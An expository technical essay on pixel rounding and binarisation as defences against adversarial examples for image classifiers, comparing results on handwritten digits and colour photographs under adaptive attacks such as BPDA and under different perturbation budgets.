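# Why rounding pixels protects digit classifiers and not photograph classifiers

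## Adversarial examples, pixel rounding and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. The network's input is a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range 0 to 1.

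Since 2013, researchers have known that small, deliberate changes to pixel values can make an accurate network misclassify a picture in which a person still sees the same object. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Pixel discretisation is one of the defences that need the least computation. Before classification, it replaces each pixel value with the nearest value in a small fixed set, called the codebook. The values in the codebook are called codewords. If the only codewords are black and white, the step is called binarisation. Binarisation protects an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits rather well. Rounding does little on colour photographs, where thermometer encoding, a more elaborate relative of it, failed against a stronger attack in 2018.

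### What counts as a small change

Whether two pictures show the same object depends on human perception, which nobody can write down as a formula. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) explains that researchers therefore use a distance as a stand-in. If g(x) is the class that the network assigns to an image x, then x′ is an adversarial example when g(x′) ≠ g(x) and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker also wants g(x′) to be one particular wrong class. Three distances are in common use, and a single mid-grey pixel with the value 0.50 is enough to show how they differ.

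- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value. Under an L∞ limit of 0.1 the attacker may move the grey pixel anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60, and may do the same to every other pixel in the picture at once.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root. Under an L2 limit of 0.5 the attacker can spend everything on the grey pixel and turn it fully black or white, or can move a hundred pixels by 0.05 each.
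- The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, however far each one moves. Under an L0 limit of 1 the attacker may set the grey pixel to any value at all and must leave the others alone.

Most of the literature on rounding uses L∞, and budgets below are L∞ budgets unless the text gives another distance.

### The datasets and their usual budgets

Six collections of pictures recur in this literature.

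- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in greyscale.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same format and the same number of classes, with shirts, boots and other clothing in place of digits.
- CIFAR-10 holds 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes such as dogs, frogs, ships and trucks, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains about 51,000 photographs of 43 kinds of road sign, with busy backgrounds and uneven light.
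- ImageNet has over 14 million photographs in some twenty thousand categories; the standard benchmark uses 1,000 of the categories and about 1.28 million training images, usually at 224 by 224 pixels.
- MS-COCO is a set of everyday scenes in which annotators have traced the outlines of objects from 80 categories, so that a researcher can separate object from background.

The usual budget is 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (about 0.016) on ImageNet, so an MNIST attacker can change a pixel almost ten times as much as a CIFAR-10 attacker. The budget is meant to be too small to change how a person would label the image. A digit is a bright stroke on a black background, which stays legible under a fairly heavy grey haze. In a photograph, small differences of shade separate fur from grass, and a change of 0.3 could wipe them out. Fashion-MNIST, with its textured fabrics,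 falls in between, and *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a budget of 0.1 for it.

The drop in ε from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet probably has more to do with image size. A 224-by-224 colour picture contains 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the attacker may change each one by the full ε, so even tiny changes add up. Researchers also fit the budget to the model, because a budget at which every model scores zero can't be used to compare them. When the underlying model had no robustness training, Chen and colleagues gave their attacker only 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on ImageNet.

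Even 8/255 may be slightly too large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a small study with human participants, that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Those pictures are not strictly adversarial examples, because a person no longer sees the same object, but benchmarks still count them as model failures.

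A common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. L0 budgets are small numbers of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) includes experiments with 5 to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 100 on ImageNet.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Most attacks use the same tools as training, a loss and its gradient. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. In training, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which L changes as each parameter changes. An attacker with a copy of the network can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign of this gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel makes the prediction worse. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases L, in a single step.

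Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x(t)), y)) ]

Here f is the network, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The projection Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and in the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, because the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide. It is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself. A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

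Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each training step the researcher runs PGD on the current batch of pictures and updates the network on the attacked versions, with their correct labels. As a formula, the aim is to find parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where δ is the attacker's change, the sum runs over the training images and PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum. The cost is considerable. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the price of an ordinary one. The method also tends to lower natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Even so, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still count it among the most effective defences on standard benchmarks.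 A model that has seen only unaltered images in training is a naturally trained model, and rounding appeals to defenders partly because they can put it in front of such a model without any of this expense.

### Why rounding stalls a plain gradient attack

For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and a codebook of k evenly spaced levels, the rounding function is

T(x) = floor((k − 1)x + 0.5) / (k − 1)

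where floor drops the fractional part. With k = 2 this is simply floor(x + 0.5): every value below 0.5 becomes 0, and every value from 0.5 upwards becomes 1. With k = 8 the codewords are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and a pixel of 0.40 becomes floor(3.3)/7 = 3/7, or about 0.43. On a colour picture the function acts on red, green and blue separately, so k = 2 leaves eight possible colours.

The graph of T is a staircase. The output is constant on each step, so the derivative T′(x) is zero there. The derivative does not exist at the k − 1 jumps, but these are isolated points. With binarisation, no pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image can fall on the jump, because it lies between the stored values 127 and 128.

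Suppose PGD attacks a network F with T in front of it. By the chain rule, the gradient of L(F(T(x)), y) with respect to a pixel is the gradient with respect to the rounded pixel multiplied by T′(x), and that product is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the update becomes x(t+1) = x(t). The attack stays at its starting point, so with a random start it tests only one random perturbation.

Adversarial examples may still exist. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.48, the defence is binarisation and the budget is 8/255. The defence turns the pixel black. An attacker can raise the pixel to 0.51 without exceeding the budget, and the defence then turns it white, so a change of 0.03 in the picture changes the network's input by 1. A picture with many such pixels could even be easier to attack with the defence than without it, and plain PGD would still find no adversarial examples.

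Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Chen and colleagues credit to Athalye and colleagues, gets around the flat treads. On the forward pass the attacker computes F(T(x)) with the real rounding step, so that every candidate picture faces the actual defence. On the backward pass, when computing the gradient, the attacker replaces T by a smooth function g that roughly resembles it. The simplest choice is g(x) = x, which treats the rounding as if it were not there. Chen and colleagues preferred a weighted average of the codewords c₁, …, c_k:

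g(x) = Σ cᵢ · e^(−β|x − cᵢ|) / Σ e^(−β|x − cᵢ|)

The nearest codeword gets the most weight, and as β grows, g approaches T. For two levels, the expression reduces to the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(β(1 − 2x))). With β = 10, the value used for MNIST, the slope at the 0.48 pixel is 4.8, while the true slope is zero. At a fully black pixel the slope is only about 0.001, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so even that is enough for the attack to start.

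### Hidden examples, measured accuracy and certificates

A defence can do well in a test either because few adversarial examples remain within the budget or because they remain and the attack misses them. Researchers call the second case gradient masking when the defence works by making gradients useless, and rounding is an obvious candidate. To address this, testers use an adaptive attack, which they design with full knowledge of the defence. Using BPDA against a rounding step is an example.

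Adaptive attacks can remove most of a defence's reported robustness. One recent defence combined a network's intermediate layers across several noisy resolutions of the image, and its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% at 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking and reduced that accuracy to 11% with standard adaptive techniques. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of these, a compression model called Hyperprior, is closer to rounding. It withstood attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but collapsed under BPDA. Discrete steps deeper inside a network cause the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a classifier with such a step, warns that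 ordinary gradient attacks on it would give a false sense of security, and attacks it through several substitute models instead.

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can try every possible change, so experimenters measure the share classified correctly under the attacks they run. This figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

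A certificate approaches the true value from below. It is a proof, for one image, that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. Take a picture whose pixels are all exactly 0 or 1, and a budget of 0.3. No black pixel can rise above 0.3 and no white one can fall below 0.7, so binarisation restores the original picture whatever the attacker does, and no future attack can overturn that conclusion. For any model and budget,

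share of images certified as correct ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

and the gap between the two ends can be wide. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are often slow to run, or score lower under actual attack than adversarially trained models do.

Most researchers now use AutoAttack to make their results comparable. It is a fixed set of four attacks: two refined versions of PGD, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Accuracy tends to be slightly lower under AutoAttack than under PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one large ImageNet model had 61.7% accuracy under a hundred steps of PGD and 60.1% under AutoAttack. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because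 adaptive attacks have often broken them. AutoAttack includes no attack designed for a rounding step, although Square Attack does not stall on one.

### What adversarial training currently reaches

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top RobustBench entry in Bunzel's July 2026 survey, *VanillaBench*, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a natural accuracy of 93.6%. The best naturally trained model classifies 99.5% of unaltered test images correctly. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) produced the top entry in *MeanSparse* by taking an adversarially trained model with 73.71% robust accuracy and adding a step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. This step could conceivably mask gradients, so the extra 1.57 points deserve some caution until someone attacks it specifically. Without that entry the benchmark figure would barely change, because *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets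 on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% natural accuracy with adversarial training alone, helped by a large supply of synthetic training images. The realistic ceiling is also below 100%, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly and that gains from larger models and more data would level off near the same figure.

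On ImageNet at 4/255, the top entry in Bunzel's list is again a MeanSparse model, with 62.12% robust accuracy (59.56% before the added step) and 78.80% natural accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher robust accuracy, 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a billion-parameter model adversarially trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web.

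## Rounding handwritten digits to black and white

On MNIST, rounding each pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary classifier gives much of the protection of adversarial training and takes almost no extra computation. The step comes from document processing, where software commonly converts scanned handwriting to pure black and white before trying to recognise it.

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, tested binarisation on 10,000 adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method. A small network with 98.96% accuracy on unaltered images misclassified all of them. Binarising the images first raised accuracy from 0% to 99.24%, while shifting each image sideways by one pixel raised it to 65.29%, and cropping and resizing raised it to 78.28%. They binarised with Otsu's method, which chooses a cutoff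 for each image from its spread of grey values, rather than with a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

Graese and colleagues concluded that for reading text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". I think the experiment was much too weak a test of the defence to support that. The attacker did not know about the rounding and had raised ε on each image only until the unprotected network misclassified it, so many of the changes were probably small enough for rounding to erase. They also accepted that their argument assumed a scanner or camera between the attacker and the network, so it did not cover someone who submits an image file directly.

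### Bit-depth reduction in feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues made rounding part of a broader method called feature squeezing. They started from the premise that a classifier's input has far more detail than the task needs, and that an attacker can exploit the surplus. They proposed two ways to reduce it, which were blurring the image slightly and storing each pixel in fewer bits, known as bit-depth reduction. Keeping i bits leaves 2^i brightness levels, so keeping one bit per pixel is binarisation, with a cutoff of 0.5.

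They tested the one-bit version on a seven-layer network. Natural accuracy barely moved, from 99.43% to 99.33%. For the attacks they used 100 test images that the network had classified correctly, with these L∞ results:

| Attack | Largest pixel change | Accuracy without rounding | Accuracy with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.30 | 54% | 92% |
| Basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) | 0.30 | 9% | 87% |
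| Carlini–Wagner, aiming at the next digit up | 0.25 | 0% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, aiming at the least likely digit | 0.28 | 0% | 100% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack always fooled the unprotected network but never fooled the one that received rounded images. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and rounding removes small changes. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) argues that blurring also undoes these attacks easily, partly because they change the image so little.

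All four attacks targeted the network without rounding, so the table doesn't cover attackers who know about the rounding. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this and did not propose rounding as a defence by itself. Their counterexample was a picture whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker has chosen.

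They proposed a detector that runs the network on the original image and on squeezed copies, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ by more than a set amount. With one-bit rounding and a light blur together, it caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, across all their attack types, and raised a false alarm on 3.98% of ordinary images. They also tested the detector against an adaptive attack that He and colleagues had devised. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded on 68% of images. Drawing the rounding cutoff at random around 0.5 reduced that to 17%, but an attacker who planned for several cutoffs at once raised it back to 46.5%.

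When Xu and colleagues clipped the adaptive attack's changes to 0.3, with the cutoff fixed, its success rate dropped to 1%. That figure deserves little weight because the attack searched without the 0.3 limit, and clipping its results afterward is a poor substitute for searching within it. The attack also predated BPDA and relied on random restarts to get past the rounding step.

### Which pixels an attacker can flip

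Whether rounding undoes a change depends only on where the pixel started. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3:

| Original value | Values within the attacker's reach | Original after rounding | Can the attacker flip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.30 | black | no |
| 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.40 | black | no |
| 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.65 | black | yes |
| 0.70 | 0.40 to 1.00 | white | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.00 | white | no |

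An attacker can't raise a pixel below 0.2 to the cutoff or lower a pixel at 0.8 or above below it. The attacker can push any pixel in between across the cutoff, and rounding then magnifies the change.

Few MNIST pixels are grey enough for an attacker to flip. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) counted about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Each image has 784 pixels, so about 78 are grey. If those are evenly spread, three quarters of them, or about 59, fall between 0.2 and 0.8, where the attacker can flip them.

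MNIST digits contain little grey because, according to Graese and colleagues, the dataset's makers binarised the digits and then enlarged them to 28 by 28 pixels. Enlarging a black-and-white picture produces intermediate shades where black meets white, so the grey pixels are probably mostly at the edges of strokes. An attacker facing the rounding step can thicken a stroke in one place and thin it in another, but can't draw on the empty background.

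Eykholt and colleagues noticed that attacks on the unprotected network often changed background pixels, and that the network gave the right answer again once those changes were gone. On MNIST, this observation doesn't show which of the two explanations for rounding's success is right. The background is black, so rounding near-black pixels to black also removes changes there.

### Thresholds that emerged from adversarial training

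At about the same time, a network learned a very similar operation without being designed to perform it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adversarially trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, using PGD with 40 steps of 0.01. Its natural accuracy was 98.8%, and its robust accuracy was 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. The network was small enough that they could inspect most of its parameters directly.

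Its first layer has 32 filters. A filter normally computes a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels, but adversarial training had left only three filters in use, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight just rescales the picture. After the usual offset and cut at zero, its output for a pixel x is

ReLU(αx − β)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and α and β are constants from training. For positive α, the output is zero for every pixel up to β/α. A dark pixel is therefore safe as long as x + ε stays below β/α. Mądry and colleagues write the condition as x < β − ε, which is the same thing when α = 1. The rest of the network receives three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

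The learned filter only partly resembles binarisation. With α = 1 and β = 0.35, values chosen here for illustration, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.30 and the output stays at 0, as it would with rounding. But if the attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the output falls from 0.65 to 0.35, and the next layer receives the full change. The filter therefore hides changes only to dark pixels, but these make up most of the picture, since 82% of the pixels are near black.

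Two copies of the network, adversarially trained from different random starting weights, both developed these filters. In both copies, the last layer was also strongly biased against predicting certain digits. Mądry and colleagues suggest that those digits are the easiest to attack and that the network has learned to require stronger evidence before predicting them.

They then tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the result on every test image. The paper gives no details of the hand-built networks, but the slope above the threshold may explain why they failed where plain rounding succeeded. A naturally trained network behind such a filter still receives every small change to the bright pixels, and a large α would magnify those changes. Rounding removes any change that doesn't move a pixel across the cutoff.

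### Attacks designed for the rounding step

In a test that the early work lacked, Chen and colleagues put two-level rounding in front of the networks that Mądry and colleagues had published and attacked the combination with BPDA, using 100 steps at ε = 0.3. Rounding raised the naturally trained network's robust accuracy from 0% to 75.39%, and further training on rounded images raised it to 80.91%. Natural accuracy fell slightly with rounding, from 99.17% to 98.76%, and recovered to 99.09% after retraining.

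Eykholt and colleagues got much the same result with their own code. They trained a network with the rounding step in place and attacked it with a momentum version of PGD, again for 100 steps at ε = 0.3, but with 20 random restarts per image. An image counted as robust only if all 20 attempts failed. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 74.64%, and natural accuracy was 98.93%.

The table below compares the results of tests by Chen and colleagues (first column of figures) with those of tests by Eykholt and colleagues (second column).

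| Network | Robust accuracy, 100 steps | Robust accuracy, 100 steps and 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained, no rounding | 0% | 0% |
| Naturally trained, rounding added afterwards | 75.39% | not tested |
| Naturally trained on rounded images | 80.91% | 74.64% |
| Adversarially trained, no rounding | 92.72% | 89.72% |
| Adversarially trained, rounding added afterwards | 97.32% | not tested |
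| Adversarially trained with rounding in place | 92.89% | 91% |

The 75.39% and 74.64% figures come from different networks. The figure comparable to 74.64% is 80.91%, and the six-point gap is about what one would expect from the extra restarts. Eykholt and colleagues also tracked their network during training with a single attempt per image, and by that measure it reached 80%.

At ε = 0.3, rounding alone leaves roughly a fifth to a quarter of digits open to attack, and the true share may be higher. Digits the network gets wrong even without an attack account for only about one percentage point of that. This is a remarkable result for a step that needs no training, but the classifier is not secure.

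Choosing the two codewords more carefully doesn't help. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that pick codewords from the pixel values in the training set, and the naturally trained network scored 75.35% with one and 75.43% with the other. Because the pixel values cluster at both ends of the scale, any sensible method picks codewords close to black and white.

The figure I trust least is the 97.32% for rounding in front of an adversarially trained network. It is less than one point below that network's natural accuracy, and adversarial training on rounded images, which should have helped, lowered it to 92.89%. One possible explanation is that the attack lacked some of the gradients it needed. BPDA gets past the rounding step, but the network behind it has thresholds of its own. Once rounding has set a grey pixel to black, a filter of the form ReLU(αx − β) is on its flat part and has a gradient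 of zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate that turning the pixel white might help the attack. This is a guess, but an attack that needs no gradients would show whether it is right. Until someone runs one, 91% to 93% is the safer estimate for the two defences together.

### Savings in training time

The combination is also attractive for its speed. On a single graphics card, Eykholt and colleagues measured 22 milliseconds per training iteration for natural training with rounding and 236 milliseconds for adversarial training. They then recorded how long each network took to reach a given robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, with one attack attempt per image.

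| Training method | Time to 80% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural training with rounding | 2.9 minutes | not reported |
| Adversarial training | 96 minutes | 273 minutes |
| Adversarial training with rounding | 3.6 minutes | 19 minutes |

Natural training with rounding reaches 80% about 33 times faster than adversarial training does, partly because each iteration takes much less computation. At 90%, where both methods run a PGD attack in every iteration, training with rounding is still 14 times faster because the network needs far fewer iterations. A plausible reason is that adversarial training without rounding spends much of its time learning thresholds, which rounding supplies from the first iteration.

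Adversarial training overtakes natural training with rounding after about 30,000 iterations. At the measured time per iteration, that takes nearly two hours, while natural training with rounding takes a few minutes. On a small device, rounding may be the only practical option of the two.

### Budgets above 0.3

At ε = 0.3 the adversarially trained network is clearly ahead of the naturally trained one with rounding. A slightly larger budget reverses the order. Eykholt and colleagues left the networks as they were and gave the attacker 0.35:

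| Network | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained with rounding | 74.64% | 64.11% |
| Adversarially trained | 89.72% | 34.88% |
| Adversarially trained with rounding | 91% | 87.13% |

Mądry and colleagues had seen the same sharp drop in accuracy in their own tests, at budgets just above the one used in training. The learned thresholds offer a likely explanation. Training at ε = 0.3 rewards the network for ignoring a black pixel that rises to 0.3, but not one that rises to 0.35. If the cutoff β/α settles just above 0.3, an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can lift every black pixel over it. About 640 pixels in each digit start at almost the same value, so they all become usable to the attacker at almost the same budget, and the network was never trained against an attack of that kind.

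Rounding uses a cutoff of 0.5 regardless of the training budget. Raising the attack budget from 0.3 to 0.35 widens the exposed range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.15–0.85, which by the rough count above adds about ten pixels to the 59 that an attacker could already flip. Accuracy declines gradually. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.35, the combined network rounds it back to 0 before applying the learned thresholds.

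Xu and colleagues found the same pattern at ε = 0.4 on the full test set. Accuracy was 14.84% with adversarial training alone, 87.60% with rounding alone and 94.21% with both. Their attacker did not know about the rounding, so the last two figures are too high. Eykholt and colleagues measured their 64.11% against an attacker who had a smaller budget but knew about the rounding.

Rounding stops protecting black pixels when changes reach 0.5. Defending against larger changes is pointless because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a digit.

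Ignoring changes is not always correct, even below 0.5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple MNIST model that rounds its input to black and white. The paper treats this model as robust to changes of up to roughly 0.5, which can only be true for pixels that start close to pure black or white. It then alters digits within that limit so that a person reads a different digit. For example, a stroke drawn at 0.45 on a black background is easy to see, but rounding deletes it. The altered picture and the original are then identical, so the model confidently gives both the original label.

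## Attacks that binarised digit classifiers do not withstand

Rounding protects digit classifiers against small changes to any number of pixels, but an attacker who can change a few pixels by a large amount can easily fool them.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3. This change has an L2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, but rounding erases it at every pixel that started near black or white. Raising one black pixel to 0.5 has an L2 length of only 0.5, and rounding turns it white. Nine such pixels have a combined length of √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, and after rounding the network receives a change of length 3. The defence can therefore double the attacker's change under an L2 limit. Under an L0 limit, rounding makes little difference because the attacker can set the chosen pixels to 0 or 1 directly.

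Grey pixels can be flipped with even smaller changes. If about 59 pixels are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, as estimated above, an attacker can flip all of them with a change of L2 length about 1.3. A length of 1.5 would be enough to flip the 29 pixels nearest the cutoff plus any eight black pixels in the picture.

The first adaptive L2 attack on the defence made it look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used an optimiser to search for small changes to the picture, rounded the picture after every step to check whether it now fooled the network, and repeated the search from random starts. The attack succeeded on every digit, and the changes had an average L2 length of 3.86 with one-bit rounding, compared with 1.38 without rounding. The average was 1.69 with two bits per pixel and 1.43 with three, almost the same as with no rounding. They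 concluded that rounding doesn't stop an attacker who knows about it. A more thorough search the following year found much smaller changes that defeated one-bit rounding.

### Six classifiers under three limits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, compared these classifiers:

- a plain convolutional network (CNN)
- the same kind of network with binarised input in training and testing (Binary CNN)
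- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture
- the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had published
- their own design, analysis by synthesis (ABS)
- ABS with binarised input at test time (Binary ABS).

ABS has a separate image generator for each digit, trained only on pictures of that digit. To classify a picture x, it searches each generator for the internal code z that best reproduces x, and picks the digit with the highest score. Leaving out constants, the score for digit c is

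max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ]

where G_c(z) is the picture that the generator produces from z, σ is a fixed noise level and K(z) is a penalty for unusual codes. The search starts from the best of 8,000 random codes and then takes 50 gradient steps. A short L2 change to x can alter the squared distance only gradually, so Schott and colleagues could derive a minimum L2 length for a successful attack, which averaged 0.69 for ABS. The derivation assumes that the search finds the best code, so it falls slightly short of a certificate.

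Schott and colleagues ran more than a dozen attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each picture. Some attacks used gradients, and they repeated these with gradients estimated numerically from the network's outputs. Others needed only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from a misclassified picture and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the prediction changes, then restores as many pixels as it can. For binarised models, the gradient attacks used the simplest form of BPDA. Schott and colleagues then set each changed pixel either to its original value or to the cutoff of 0.5, which made the change smaller without affecting the rounded picture. The paper by He and colleagues describes no such step, which may account for part of their larger figure.

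The first number in each cell below is the median distance, the size of change at which accuracy falls to 50%. The second is robust accuracy, the accuracy under attack when changes are limited to a fixed size.

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | L∞, budget 0.3 | L2, budget 1.5 | L0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Binary CNN | 98.5% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
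| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 0.19 / 22% | 1.5 / 53% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 / 8% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

Binarising the plain CNN's input quadrupled the median L∞ distance but slightly shortened the median L2 distance. For ABS, L∞ likewise rose from 0.23 to 0.44, while L2 fell from 2.3 to 1.3. Rounding increased the L0 distance by only two pixels for the CNN and by 14 for ABS. However, the L0 figures come from only two attacks, the Pointwise Attack and random specks, and neither uses gradients. A better attack could lower these figures considerably.

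The network that Mądry and colleagues trained is the weakest of the six against L0 attacks, which need to change a median of only four pixels to fool it. Its training never brightened a black pixel beyond 0.3, so it probably never learned to handle an isolated white one. In ABS, a few wrong pixels add only a limited amount to the squared distance between the picture and its reconstruction.

Schott and colleagues also claim that adversarial training does little better than binarising the input. This is true of median L∞ distance, which is 0.34 for both networks. But it is an overstatement at the standard budget of 0.3, where accuracy is 88% with adversarial training and 64% with binarised input.

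More usefully, they observe that the ranking depends on the cutoff. At 0.3, the adversarially trained network beats Binary ABS by 11 points. At 0.35, its accuracy is below 50%, while that of Binary ABS is still above 50%. The Binary CNN is also below 50% at 0.35, whereas the rounded network that Eykholt and colleagues tested kept about 64%. The networks differ, but some of the gap is probably because the Binary CNN faced many kinds of attack combined.

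ABS is not a practical replacement. It reached only 54% natural accuracy in a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that its internal search blocks ordinary gradients, which could make it seem more robust than it is. Its failures do look more sensible, because the smallest L2 changes that fooled it often produced a picture that a person might also hesitate over, while those that fooled the CNN and the Binary CNN were almost invisible.

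### How learned thresholds mislead L2 attacks

No single attack was best against every model. On the Binary CNN, the Boundary Attack needed perturbations with a median L2 length of 3.3, while an L2 version of PGD needed only 1.0. On the adversarially trained network, the Boundary Attack needed only 1.4, while PGD needed 4.8. Testing that network with PGD alone would have made it look very robust in L2, and Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5.

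Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the discrepancy to the network's learned thresholds. In one of the published networks, two of the three active filters switch on once a pixel passes about 0.3, with slopes of 0.6 and 1.34, and the third switches on at about 0.7, with a slope of 0.86. All three filters output zero for a black pixel and for the same pixel raised to 0.3. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise it any further, so the zero gradient correctly indicates that changing the pixel has no effect. An L2 attacker can raise the pixel to 0.8 and switch on all three filters, but the gradient at the starting point is still zero. The attack therefore gets almost no useful gradient from the black background, for the same reason that plain PGD stalls on a rounding step.

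Tramèr and Boneh trained networks of the same design against different attacks and tested each network on 1,000 digits. They also used L1 limits, which cap the sum of all the pixel changes. The limits were 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. The last column gives accuracy when the attacker may choose any of the three limits for each picture.

| Attacks used in training | L2, PGD only | L2, Boundary Attack only | L2, all attacks | Any of the three limits |
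|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Strongest of L∞, L1 and L2 | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Under PGD, the network never trained on L2 attacks scored higher than the one trained on them. Its real L2 accuracy was 60 points lower. This is also a problem for adversarial training, which rewards a network for withstanding PGD even if adversarial examples remain. The networks trained on all three limits also learned thresholds, which partly masked their weaknesses in the same way.

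Some of the conflict between limits may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, usually equal to the class, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. A small L∞ change can shift all the weak features to the opposite class, while an L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature without changing the weak ones. A +1 input after the L∞ change and a −1 input after the L1 change then both have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. No classifier can tell them apart, so its average accuracy under the two attacks is no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

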